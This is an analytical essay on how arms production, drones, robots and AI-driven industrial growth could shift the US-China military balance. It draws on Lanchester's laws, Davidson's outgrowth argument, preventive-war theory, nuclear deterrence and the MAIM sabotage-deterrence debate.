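In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why a numerical advantage might matter more than it seems to. Suppose every unit on each side can see and shoot at the enemy. The larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so it gains twice. If A and B are the numbers on each side, and a and b are how quickly one unit of each side destroys enemy units, then

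losses of A per hour = b × B, and losses of B per hour = a × A

It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle. This is the square law. If 2,000 units fight 1,000 equally good ones to the end, the number left is

√(2,000² − 1,000²) = √3,000,000 ≈ 1,732

The larger side loses 268 units while destroying 1,000. Each unit on the smaller side would have to be four times as effective to fight the larger side to a draw.

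Lanchester's linear law covers fighting in which numbers help less. In a narrow pass, only a few soldiers on each side can fight at a time. When gunners fire blindly into an area, a larger force gives them more to hit. In both cases, if 2,000 units fight 1,000 of equal quality to the end, 1,000 of the larger force survive, and the smaller force would need only twice the quality to draw. If one side has ten times as many units, the other needs 100 times the quality to draw under the square law and ten times under the linear law.

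Real battles rarely meet the conditions of either law. Forces hide, retreat, get reinforcements or arrive a few at a time. Under the square law, 1,500 units would lose to 2,000 units of equal quality. But if the 2,000 arrived in two groups of 1,000, the 1,500 would destroy the first group and have 1,118 units left, then destroy the second and have 500 left. Analysts who have fitted the equations to daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes disagree about which law applies, if either does.

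A fleet's defences can stop only so many missiles at once. If they can shoot down 80, then no missiles get through from a salvo of 80, 20 get through from a salvo of 100, and 80 get through from a salvo of 160. Near that threshold, a small increase in the number of missiles can turn an attack that does no damage into one that destroys the fleet.

### What numbers leave out

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces matters more than how much they have. Modern weapons are so deadly that troops survive only if they disperse, use cover, move under covering fire, and hold reserves well behind the front. An army that does this well can limit the damage even from a much stronger enemy. Biddle finds that common measures of material strength, such as GDP and military spending, predict the winners of past wars barely better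 than chance.

One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks than the Germans and control of the air. They lost hundreds of tanks and failed to break through, because the German defences were deep and the British tanks advanced without enough infantry. The Germans still lost Normandy within weeks, which fits Harrison's account, since output can decide a long enough war even though skill can decide a battle. But Biddle writes mainly about land warfare, and ships at sea have much less cover than soldiers in a wood.

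AI could spread some of this skill. If it learned to plan a defence as well as the best staff officers, an army could give every battalion a copy, though soldiers would still have to carry out the plan under fire. This would help badly trained armies most, so it could even out skill sooner than a long war does and make numbers matter more.

Drones also still need people. Portal Obronny reports that Russia planned to expand its drone forces from 101,000 to 165,500 troops by the end of 2026, and cut operator training from three months to two to do it. AI that let one operator control 20 drones would largely remove this limit. This may be the clearest case of software letting an army use more hardware.

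AI can also help weapons find and hit their targets, especially when an enemy jams a drone's radio link. The Archer AI drone, made by the American firm Neros, can fly itself to a target once an operator has chosen it, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reports that the winner of the Pentagon's first contest, with 99.3 points out of 100, was a drone that trails up to 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and so has no radio link to jam.

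Amir (2026) reports in *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO* that the winner fell from that lead to fourth place within months. In Ukraine, interceptor drones that cost under $2,000 each now bring down much larger Russian attack drones. The Ukrainian defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day. A huge stock of one design could lose much of its value before a war began. Faster design with AI would probably make this worse, which is a reason to keep factories flexible as well as large.

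AI would help much less with range and supply. It can plan better routes, but a drone's battery holds the same energy whether a person or an AI flies it, and a ship still takes weeks to cross the Pacific and return for more missiles.

### American and Chinese arms output

China has the larger navy by number of ships. The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power counted more than 370 ships and submarines and expected 435 by 2030, while the US Navy had just under 300. American ships are larger on average and carry more missiles, but American shipyards are slow and have been delivering about 1.2 attack submarines a year against a target of two.

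A US Navy intelligence slide that became public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at over 200 times America's. The figure mostly reflects merchant ships, which the United States hardly builds any more, so it greatly exaggerates the gap in warships. It is a better measure of who could repair damaged ships and replace lost transports in a long war.

China doesn't publish its missile production. The same Pentagon report estimated that it had roughly 3,000 land-based missiles with less than intercontinental range, but that is a stock, not a yearly output. The American PAC-3 MSE line can make about 600 interceptors a year, and the war with Iran has used up much of the stock. Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* summarizes a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States has lost between half and two-thirds of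 its missile interceptors since June 2025.

The gap is probably widest in small drones. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, largely from cheap Chinese parts (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Chinese suppliers therefore already make enough motors, cameras and batteries for two armies at war. It is unknown how many finished military drones China makes, but it could almost certainly make millions a year.

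### The Pentagon's drone purchases

The main American answer is the Drone Dominance Program, which began in December 2025. Companies compete in a series of trials called Gauntlets, and the best performers get the largest orders. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Maps Major Drone Purchases* describes the original plan to buy 340,000 small attack drones by January 2028. The first phase would deliver 30,000 by July 2026 at $5,000 each, and the last would deliver 150,000 at about $2,300 each. By June 2026 the program had a more modest target of more than 200,000 drones by 2027, at about $3,000 each, according to *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, a Pentagon release reposted by Alaska Native News.

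Deliveries have been slow. By 25 August the Pentagon's public tracker showed orders for 22,320 drones from the first round and deliveries of 13,440. Only three of the 11 companies had delivered everything after more than five months, although the schedule allowed four and a half. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China, because American law bars the military from using Chinese ones. The programme's managers expected this and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand.

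The second round was harder. Companies had to find and hit targets up to 15 kilometres away, partly at night and against jamming, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Neros is to supply 14,000 of them, and Perennial Autonomy, which Eric Schmidt founded, is to supply 8,000.

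Even on the lowest estimate in the table, Ukraine makes about 13,700 drones a day, slightly more than the Pentagon had received from the whole first round. The United States may not need millions of short-range drones, since it has no land border with an enemy. But the programme is also meant to create an industry that could make them, and so far that industry can't fill a modest order on time.

American forces are spending heavily on defence against drones too. In 2026 the Pentagon sent Central Command, which covers the Middle East, over 24,000 counter-drone systems but about 1,300 attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

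### Which limits on munitions robots would remove

Robots would ease the shortage of skilled workers, but they would do less about the other limits on missile and shell output.

| What limits output | Would capable robots remove it? |
|---|---|
| Skilled labour for machining, filling and assembly | Mostly, once robots are reliable enough to handle explosives |
| Explosives and the acids used to make them | Only after they had helped to build new chemical plants |
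| Rocket motors | Partly, but propellant still needs days to cure and makers must test new production lines |
| Gun barrels | Partly, but makers also need special steel and forging machines |
| Small or irregular government orders | No |

More factory workers, human or robotic, cannot raise the output of shells when there is a shortage of explosives to fill them. Russia makes concentrated nitric acid, which it needs for both explosives and gunpowder, at only two sites, Berezniki and Novomoskovsk. Dagens reports that trouble at either could slow shell production. The United States has also been short of explosives. It stopped making TNT in 1986, and the Army did not order a new plant, in Kentucky, until 2024.

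Two firms, Northrop Grumman and Aerojet Rocketdyne, have long made most American rocket motors, though several newcomers are now building plants. Robots could pour propellant and inspect the results, which would also keep people away from a dangerous job. They could help most by building more plants at the same time. Missile output would therefore rise tenfold only some time after the number of robots did, and only if the government had ordered the missiles.

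### Humanoids as soldiers

The Chinese and American armed forces are both studying humanoids for combat. *From dance floor to war* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, studies and other records. In an August 2025 paper, researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology modelled an assault on an occupied building, in which six robots joined two teams of troops to clear it room by room. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or small vehicles. The researchers expected the equipment to be available in five to ten years. Reuters found no evidence that any Chinese unit had deployed an armed humanoid.

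The Chinese military's purchases of humanoid technology are still small. Segye Ilbo reports that it invited bids for humanoids in May 2025 and budgeted about $300,000 in June 2026 for a system that collects movement data and classifies the terrain a robot can cross. In August the state arms maker Norinco showed a humanoid called Fuxi, which copies the movements of an operator several kilometres away. Such a robot would keep a soldier out of danger, but the army would still need one soldier for each robot.

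The US Army ran a humanoid competition from August 2025 to September 2026. IHMC, a Florida research institute, won the category for complete robots with Alex, a humanoid that recognised a door and got through it in 34 seconds without human help. That is impressive for a robot but slow for a soldier under fire. The Army also gave a prize for a silent hydrogen fuel cell, presumably because current humanoids use so much power. It has offered up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, less than the cost of one Tomahawk missile.

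In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine and co-founder of the American firm Foundation, defends the human shape for military robots because a humanoid could get into a Humvee or stand behind a machine gun. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells humanoids, but he admits that hands remain one of the biggest problems. He says the most interest so far has been in using humanoids to maintain aircraft, especially drones at remote bases.

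Humanoid robots are more convincing for maintenance than for combat. They still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that robots with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy for scouting and carrying supplies. Ukraine already uses ground robots on a large scale. Zelensky said they carried out over 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that in April his forces had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones. China's lead in humanoids is therefore weak evidence of its strength in battle today, and humanoids would probably help an army more in missile factories than in combat.

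### A tenfold rise in output and a war over Taiwan

In 2023 CSIS published *The First Battle of the Next War*, a report on a war game in which China invades Taiwan. CSIS ran the game 24 times. The invasion usually failed, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and many other warships in a few weeks. It also ran out of its best long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. Chinese missiles destroyed most of the lost American and Japanese aircraft on the ground at their bases.

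Making anti-ship missiles at ten times the usual rate would help the United States considerably if it started well before the war. A year of this would let American bombers keep attacking the invasion fleet for weeks instead of days, but they couldn't sink ten times as many ships each day without more aircraft, crews and safe runways. If the increase began only when the war did, most of the extra missiles would arrive after the first battles.

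Extra interceptors might help even more, because American stocks are low and, without them, Chinese missiles could shut the bases that everything else depends on. Ten times as many fighters would add much less if they had to park on the same few airfields.

Small drones cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. They could be very useful to Taiwan against landing craft near its beaches, but only if they were already on the island, since China would try to stop deliveries. Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to fill the strait with drones and make it an "unmanned hellscape" for about a month while other forces arrived. That would take larger drones, boats and submarines with much longer range.

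China would gain most from more missiles and landing ships. Extra missiles could exhaust Taiwanese and American interceptors, and extra ships could carry a larger first wave of troops. But ten times as many ships could not all land at once, because Taiwan has few suitable beaches and ports and the defenders know where they are. The troops would arrive in groups, as in the example where 1,500 units beat 2,000. They would also need fuel, food and ammunition every day, carried by ships that are hard to hide. China's industrial advantage would probably help it more in a long blockade, which would give its shipyards and factories time to replace losses, though nuclear weapons might stop either side from fighting that long.

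If China and the United States both increased arms output tenfold, American forces in the Pacific could become more exposed to a surprise attack unless the United States also built more bases, spread its aircraft out or strengthened their shelters. Suppose China could fire 100 missiles at an American base and the defenders could shoot down 80, so 20 got through. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 200 would get through to the same base.

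## Whether a production lead could become lasting dominance

When two rivals raise their arms output together, neither gains a lead in production. A state that starts before its rival does gain one, and the size of the lead depends on how fast output grows. If two economies differ only in when they start,

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

| Head start | Output doubles every 30 years | Every 5 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
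|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.05 | 1.3 | 4 | 256 |

Whole economies have recently doubled their output roughly every thirty years. At that pace, a two-year head start gives a state about 5 percent more output, which a rival might hardly notice. If output doubles every year, the same head start gives it four times as much output as its rival.

If both economies double every year, though, a fourfold lead stays fourfold. If the leader reaches a limit on land or energy, a rival with similar resources reaches the same limit two years later and the lead disappears. For the lead to last, the leader has to keep growing faster than its rival, or use the years when it is ahead to stop the rival from catching up.

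### The argument that one country could outgrow the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and he deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

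His main argument starts from the accelerating growth that robots and learning might bring. Suppose that an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Its output after t years is then

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and the constant k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If k is 0.05, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 10 percent a year and an economy of size 1 at 5 percent.

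| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11 |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year ten, so some physical limit would have to stop its growth before then. The smaller economy follows the same path ten years later and reaches 2.0 in year ten. The delay stays the same, but the gap in output widens as growth speeds up.

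In a more realistic example from Davidson, a country with an economy 50 percent larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3 percent a year. If output eventually doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much as its rival.

In Binder's model, an economy's growth rate depends on its methods, so a large economy and a small one with the same methods grow equally fast. The large economy grows faster only if it improves its methods sooner, because it can fund more research and learn more from its greater output. Davidson's argument therefore depends on the leader keeping that knowledge to itself.

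### Why the leader would need half the world economy

Small economies can grow as part of a larger one by trading. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries had the same AI and traded with one another, together they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country, or a group of countries that trade among themselves, needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

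He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent to 8 percent. If AI multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, the United States would produce over 70 percent of the total. The same calculation for China gives two-thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries, and other countries still produced more than 90 percent of world output at the end of it.

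On Davidson's figures, an alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would start with just over 50 percent of world output, but its head start would depend heavily on who belonged. With 50.5 percent, the allies would be only about eight months ahead of the rest of the world at today's growth rate. If they kept that eight-month lead until output doubled every year, they would produce 1.6 times as much as the rest of the world. If South Korea and Taiwan joined and added roughly 2.5 percentage points, the lead would be nearly four years and the allies would produce about 15 times as much. Without the European Union, the allies would start with less than half of world output and would fall behind.

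GDP includes services like haircuts and legal advice, which don't help to build robots. China's share of world manufacturing is much closer to a majority than its share of world GDP.

Even a country with more than half of world output would not make everything it needed. Davidson accepts that the United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. He imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and if its output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or reduce its dependence gradually.

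This argument is weak because it assumes that everyone would suffer equally. If the leader made 60 percent of world output and lost two-thirds of it, while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would then produce the same amount. A leader that couldn't replace its chips or precision machine tools for five years might also stop growing while its rivals kept growing.

### Copying as a check on the leader

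Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to the idea that a production lead could become lasting dominance. The leader has to discover new methods, while other countries can copy them, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques that American companies had developed. A government can try to guard its software, but it can hardly stop a rival from getting hold of one robot and taking it apart.

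The leader's own companies would spread the technology too, because they could earn far more by selling their AI's services to factories abroad. If an American AI taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Davidson imagines two situations in which a government would try hard enough. A small group might seize power with the help of obedient AI systems and pursue dominance for its own sake. More plausibly, the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on chips to AGI in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

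One of the *AI 2027* forecasters objected in the essay's comments that copying would be far too slow. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, people elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop, because AI systems would replace the engineers whom a rival could hire or bribe.

Davidson replied that other countries would have or buy powerful AI too, so their copying would also speed up. His critic had been imagining a superintelligence on only one side. Davidson then conceded that a six-month gap during very rapid AI progress could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought faster and better, and that this might be too much for a German firm using Chinese AI to overcome. But he expects the burst of software progress to run out eventually. Laggards would soon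 have AI that was about as good, and they could catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead.

The outcome depends on how much the leader can build before its rivals' AI catches up. If output doubles yearly, as Davidson and Binder expect just after AGI, a six-month lead in AI would give the leader only about 40 percent more output. If output doubled every month, the same lead would give it 64 times the output. The critic expects much faster doubling once superintelligence has designed new machines, and puts the chance of nanotechnology within three months above 5 percent. Judging by real factories, a short lead in AI would not be enough for lasting dominance.

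Complex weapons are harder to copy, as China's long effort to match the F-22 showed. A leading state might therefore lose its advantage in robots fairly soon but keep it for a decade in submarines and jet engines.

### The risk of setting a precedent

Davidson's last objection is that a majority that had outgrown everyone else could itself split in the same way. Suppose that 100 people have equal shares of the economy and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to join the original bloc.

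Davidson doubts that this would stop a single country, because its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. He also thinks a shared ideology, such as support for democracy, could hold an alliance together. This second argument is less convincing, because Germany or Japan would have to trust Washington not to leave them behind next, and the FCC's restrictions on foreign-made robots already apply to their products.

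He concludes that the leader in AI could plausibly reach half of world output and outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He is unsure whether the United States or an American-led bloc could pass 90 percent.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. If a company had bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor matched its AI, it would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else. He would bet against this, although comments he received persuaded him that it was more plausible than he had thought.

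A country that was already far ahead might make its lead permanent by taking unowned resources, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the sun's energy in space, and Davidson doesn't settle whether the first to arrive could take nearly all of it. No industry exists to collect it, so the claim is of little use for judging the next decade or two.

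Accidents could also erode a lead. RAND (2026) argues that the value of advanced AI to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. If a state automated its factories two years early and a shared software fault then forced it to shut half of them, it would lose one of the two doublings it had gained.

### Why a declining state might attack

Rivals could respond to a production lead with a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why two rational states might fight such a war even though both know it will leave them worse off.

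Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and the winner of a war gets all of it. The declining state would win with probability 0.5 today, but only 0.2 once its rival has automated its arms industry. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined arms output, a two-year head start for the rival would cause this drop when output doubles every year, because the declining state's share would fall from a half to a fifth. If output doubled only every 30 years, the same head start would reduce the declining state's chance from 0.50 to 0.49.

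| Cost of war to each side | Value to the declining state of fighting now | Most the rival would concede later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | everything |

In the top row, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the declining state. Later, the rival could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would never give up more than 0.3 to avoid one. The declining state therefore does better by attacking now. Both states would prefer a permanent, even split, but the rival can't commit to keeping it once it is stronger, and no court can enforce it.

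When war costs each side 0.4, fighting now is worth only 0.1 to the declining state, and its rival might later concede as much as 0.6. This makes peace possible but not certain. A later war would be worth less than nothing to the declining state, so a rival that bargained hard could offer it almost nothing.

These figures assume that whatever the rising state concedes before the balance shifts is small compared with what is at stake afterwards. That is reasonable if the shift takes a year or two. If it took 30 years, the rising state could offer generous terms for most of that time, and the other state might gain more from those terms than from a war.

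*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the speed of a shift in power matters for the same reason in several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when the balance of power shifts in one step by more than the states would together lose by fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.3 and the combined loss is 0.2. If the same shift came in ten steps of 0.03, the two states could adjust their bargain a little each time. By this reasoning, an industrial explosion would be more dangerous than the gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if both led to the same balance.

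Powell adds that a state may attack because peace is expensive. Matching a rival's arms production indefinitely may eventually cost more than a war that removes the threat. The cost of peace would be unusually high for two automated economies that put most of their output into weapons.

Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but wasn't the only cause, since they hoped at first that Russia would back down.

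The rising state can reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes let rivals match their territorial gains for this reason. A modern equivalent might be sharing robots or building factories more slowly. A government that believed it was about to win would find this hard to accept.

Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* applies the theory to the United States and China and warns of armed conflict as the Chinese economy overtakes the American one. China's share of world manufacturing more than tripled between 2004 and 2022 without such a war. This fits Powell's point about gradual shifts, but both countries also have nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from this case whether the gradual shift or the weapons explain the absence of war.

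### Nuclear weapons against a production lead

Nuclear war belongs in the bottom row of the table. If each side would lose as much in a war as everything in dispute is worth, attacking is worse than conceding all of it. That removes the declining state's reason to attack early and deters the leader from later using its larger arsenal to conquer its rival. This holds as long as each side has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate.

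Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked the point, but answered that a country so far ahead in technology would probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate eventually.

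Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, which RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. He argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, because both are enormously complex and nobody can test them in real conditions. He says the other side can also respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from outside networks and other ways to deliver a bomb.

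Mass production could help an attacker with part of this. Suppose a state launches 500 warheads, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping its target. With six interceptors for every warhead, or 3,000 in all, there is still about a 30 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through. If the warheads came with 5,000 convincing decoys, the defender would need 33,000 interceptors for the same result. No country could build that many today, but one with an automated economy might.

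However, the calculation overstates how well the defence would work, because it assumes that each interceptor fails independently of the others. If all of them had the same faulty sensor, hundreds of warheads could get through at once. Building more interceptors would not correct the fault, and the defender might discover it only during the attack.

Sensors may be the greater threat to deterrence, since retaliation relies heavily on submarines that nobody can find. A drone that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away would cover about 80 square kilometres of sea, so watching a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would take about 125,000 drones. Following submarines from port, as in *AI 2027*, would take only a few thousand. Quiet submarines are very hard to detect at such distances, and the submarines' owner could destroy or mislead the drones. An attacker with a 95 percent chance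 of finding each of ten submarines would still have a 40 percent chance of missing at least one.

A production lead could therefore weaken deterrence, but only if it were very large and lasted for years, and the rival would see much of the preparation. The preparation could be the most dangerous period, because a state that thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate would have a much stronger reason to attack than one that only expected worse terms of trade. Brundage gives a similar warning in the RAND collection.

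A production leader could also gain a lot despite nuclear deterrence. Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and would depend on an ally's willingness to risk nuclear war for them. A threat of nuclear retaliation might not be believable in a blockade or a dispute over a few islands. The leader could therefore dominate its region even if it could never invade its main rival.

### Preventive attack in the race for advanced AI

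*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines whether the race for AGI could itself provoke an attack. It sets out the factors that would make a state more or less likely to strike and applies them to AGI development. Much depends on what leaders believe about the technology. The newsletter Import AI points out that experts who convince governments of AI's importance may therefore also make an attack more likely.

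Mistaken beliefs about a rival's capabilities can be enough to prompt an attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop a nuclear weapons programme that turned out not to exist. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, even if they are wrong. He describes three ways to discourage an attack: make it likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the other side something better than attacking. Retaliation is difficult after covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

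Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer, but Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments careless. Powell's theory suggests that a sudden shift in power also gives a rival more reason to attack. A very sudden shift might leave the rival no time to do so, but even a fast industrial build-out would give it a year or more to notice and act.

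### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that any state close to controlling a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project by secretly spoiling the AI's training or, if necessary, damaging data centres. Knowing this, no state would make an open bid for dominance. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

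Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025) objects that the plan's threat of sabotage is unilateral and coercive. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because a bid to dominate the world through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. The reply is reasonable for a project that everyone recognises as such a bid. But the same AI that might dominate the world would also design medicines and run factories, and its owners would say they wanted it only for work of that kind.

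Critics also doubt that states would act in time. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and two colleagues have argued that governments may lack the foresight to take drastic action against a rival. AI Frontiers answers that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on foreign AI projects and prepare attacks on data centres. That explains how a state would have the means ready, but it doesn't show that a president would order an attack on the basis of a disputed forecast.

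In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats. Restraint faces the problem Fearon identified, because each side has to trust the other to keep its promise after the balance of power has shifted.

### Whether factories are easier targets

MAIM concerns AI projects, but a state that feared its rival's production could apply the same idea to factories, which are easier to see. Analysts can use satellite images to spot a plant the size of Tesla's in Texas during construction and to count the lorries that arrive. Progress in AI may consist of a better algorithm running on computers that look the same as before. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors could check an agreement only by prying into a state's military and economic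 secrets.

A rival could measure a state's industrial capacity fairly well and still misjudge what the state intended to do with it. A plant that makes humanoid robots for warehouses could also make them for munitions factories, and a drone factory looks much the same whether its customers are farmers or soldiers.

Factories are also harder to put out of action for long. German arms production kept rising until mid-1944 despite heavy Allied bombing. A fast-growing economy would recover quickly from an attack. If output doubles every year, destroying half of a rival's factories sets it back by one year, and destroying 90 percent sets it back by a little over three. To stop the rival from growing, the attacker would have to destroy half of its capacity every year, which would be continuing war rather than deterrence.

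An attacker would do better to aim at whatever the whole industry depends on, such as power stations or the few plants that make a scarce chemical or machine. Russia, for example, makes concentrated nitric acid at two sites. Data centres are similar targets because a few large ones may run thousands of factories, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But a state can keep copies of its AI elsewhere, so an attack on data centres might interrupt production only until the state found other chips to run those copies.

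Covert sabotage carries less risk of war than an open attack. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and Iran did not respond with open war. Factories run by AI could be more vulnerable to such attacks than those run by people, because one flaw in a shared system could stop every plant at once. But the owner could probably repair the software faster than Iran could replace centrifuges, unless the attack had also made the machines damage themselves.

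Bombing a rival's factories would be an open attack on its territory, and if the rival had nuclear weapons, the attacker would risk retaliation to gain a year or two. The United States and China are therefore unlikely to attack each other this way while each can still retaliate. A state without nuclear weapons would have much less protection if it tried to become a leading industrial power through automation.

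## What governments can plan for now

Governments have to write budgets before anyone knows which of the four views is right. One of their hardest decisions is whether to build weapons now or to build factories that could make many more weapons later.

### Weapons now or factories first

Suppose a state can either make 100 weapons a year or use the same plants and workers to build more plants. Each year it spends only on building plants doubles its capacity. The table shows how many new weapons it has at the end of each year.

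| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons from the start | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| One year of building plants first | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
| Two years | 0 | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Three years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Four years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |

A state that reinvests for three years before making weapons has none until year four, but after five years it has more than three times as many as if it had made them from the start. A fourth year of reinvestment does not increase the five-year total. Reinvesting for only one year has little downside, because the state catches up by the end of the second year.

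The risk of an early war is a reason not to delay weapons production. If the chance of war is 5 percent a year, there is a 14 percent chance that one starts in the first three years, when the state has only its old weapons. At 20 percent a year, the chance is 49 percent. A rival that sees the new plants going up may also attack before they start making weapons. A state with full arsenals can take this risk more easily than the United States, which has used up many of its interceptors.

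The case for waiting is stronger if weapons become obsolete quickly. If each weapon loses half its military value with every year of age, then at the end of year five the 500 weapons would be worth as much as 194 new ones, and the 1,600 as much as 1,200. This assumes that the plants can switch to new designs. If a new design needs different machines, the plants may become obsolete too.

The choice depends mainly on how fast capacity can grow. If reinvestment raised capacity by only 20 percent a year, three years of reinvestment would yield 346 weapons by year five, and the total would not overtake the first plan's until year eight. Over five years, building plants first yields more weapons only if capacity grows by more than 25 percent a year. So a government should build plants first if it expects Binder's yearly doubling, and buy weapons if it expects slow growth.

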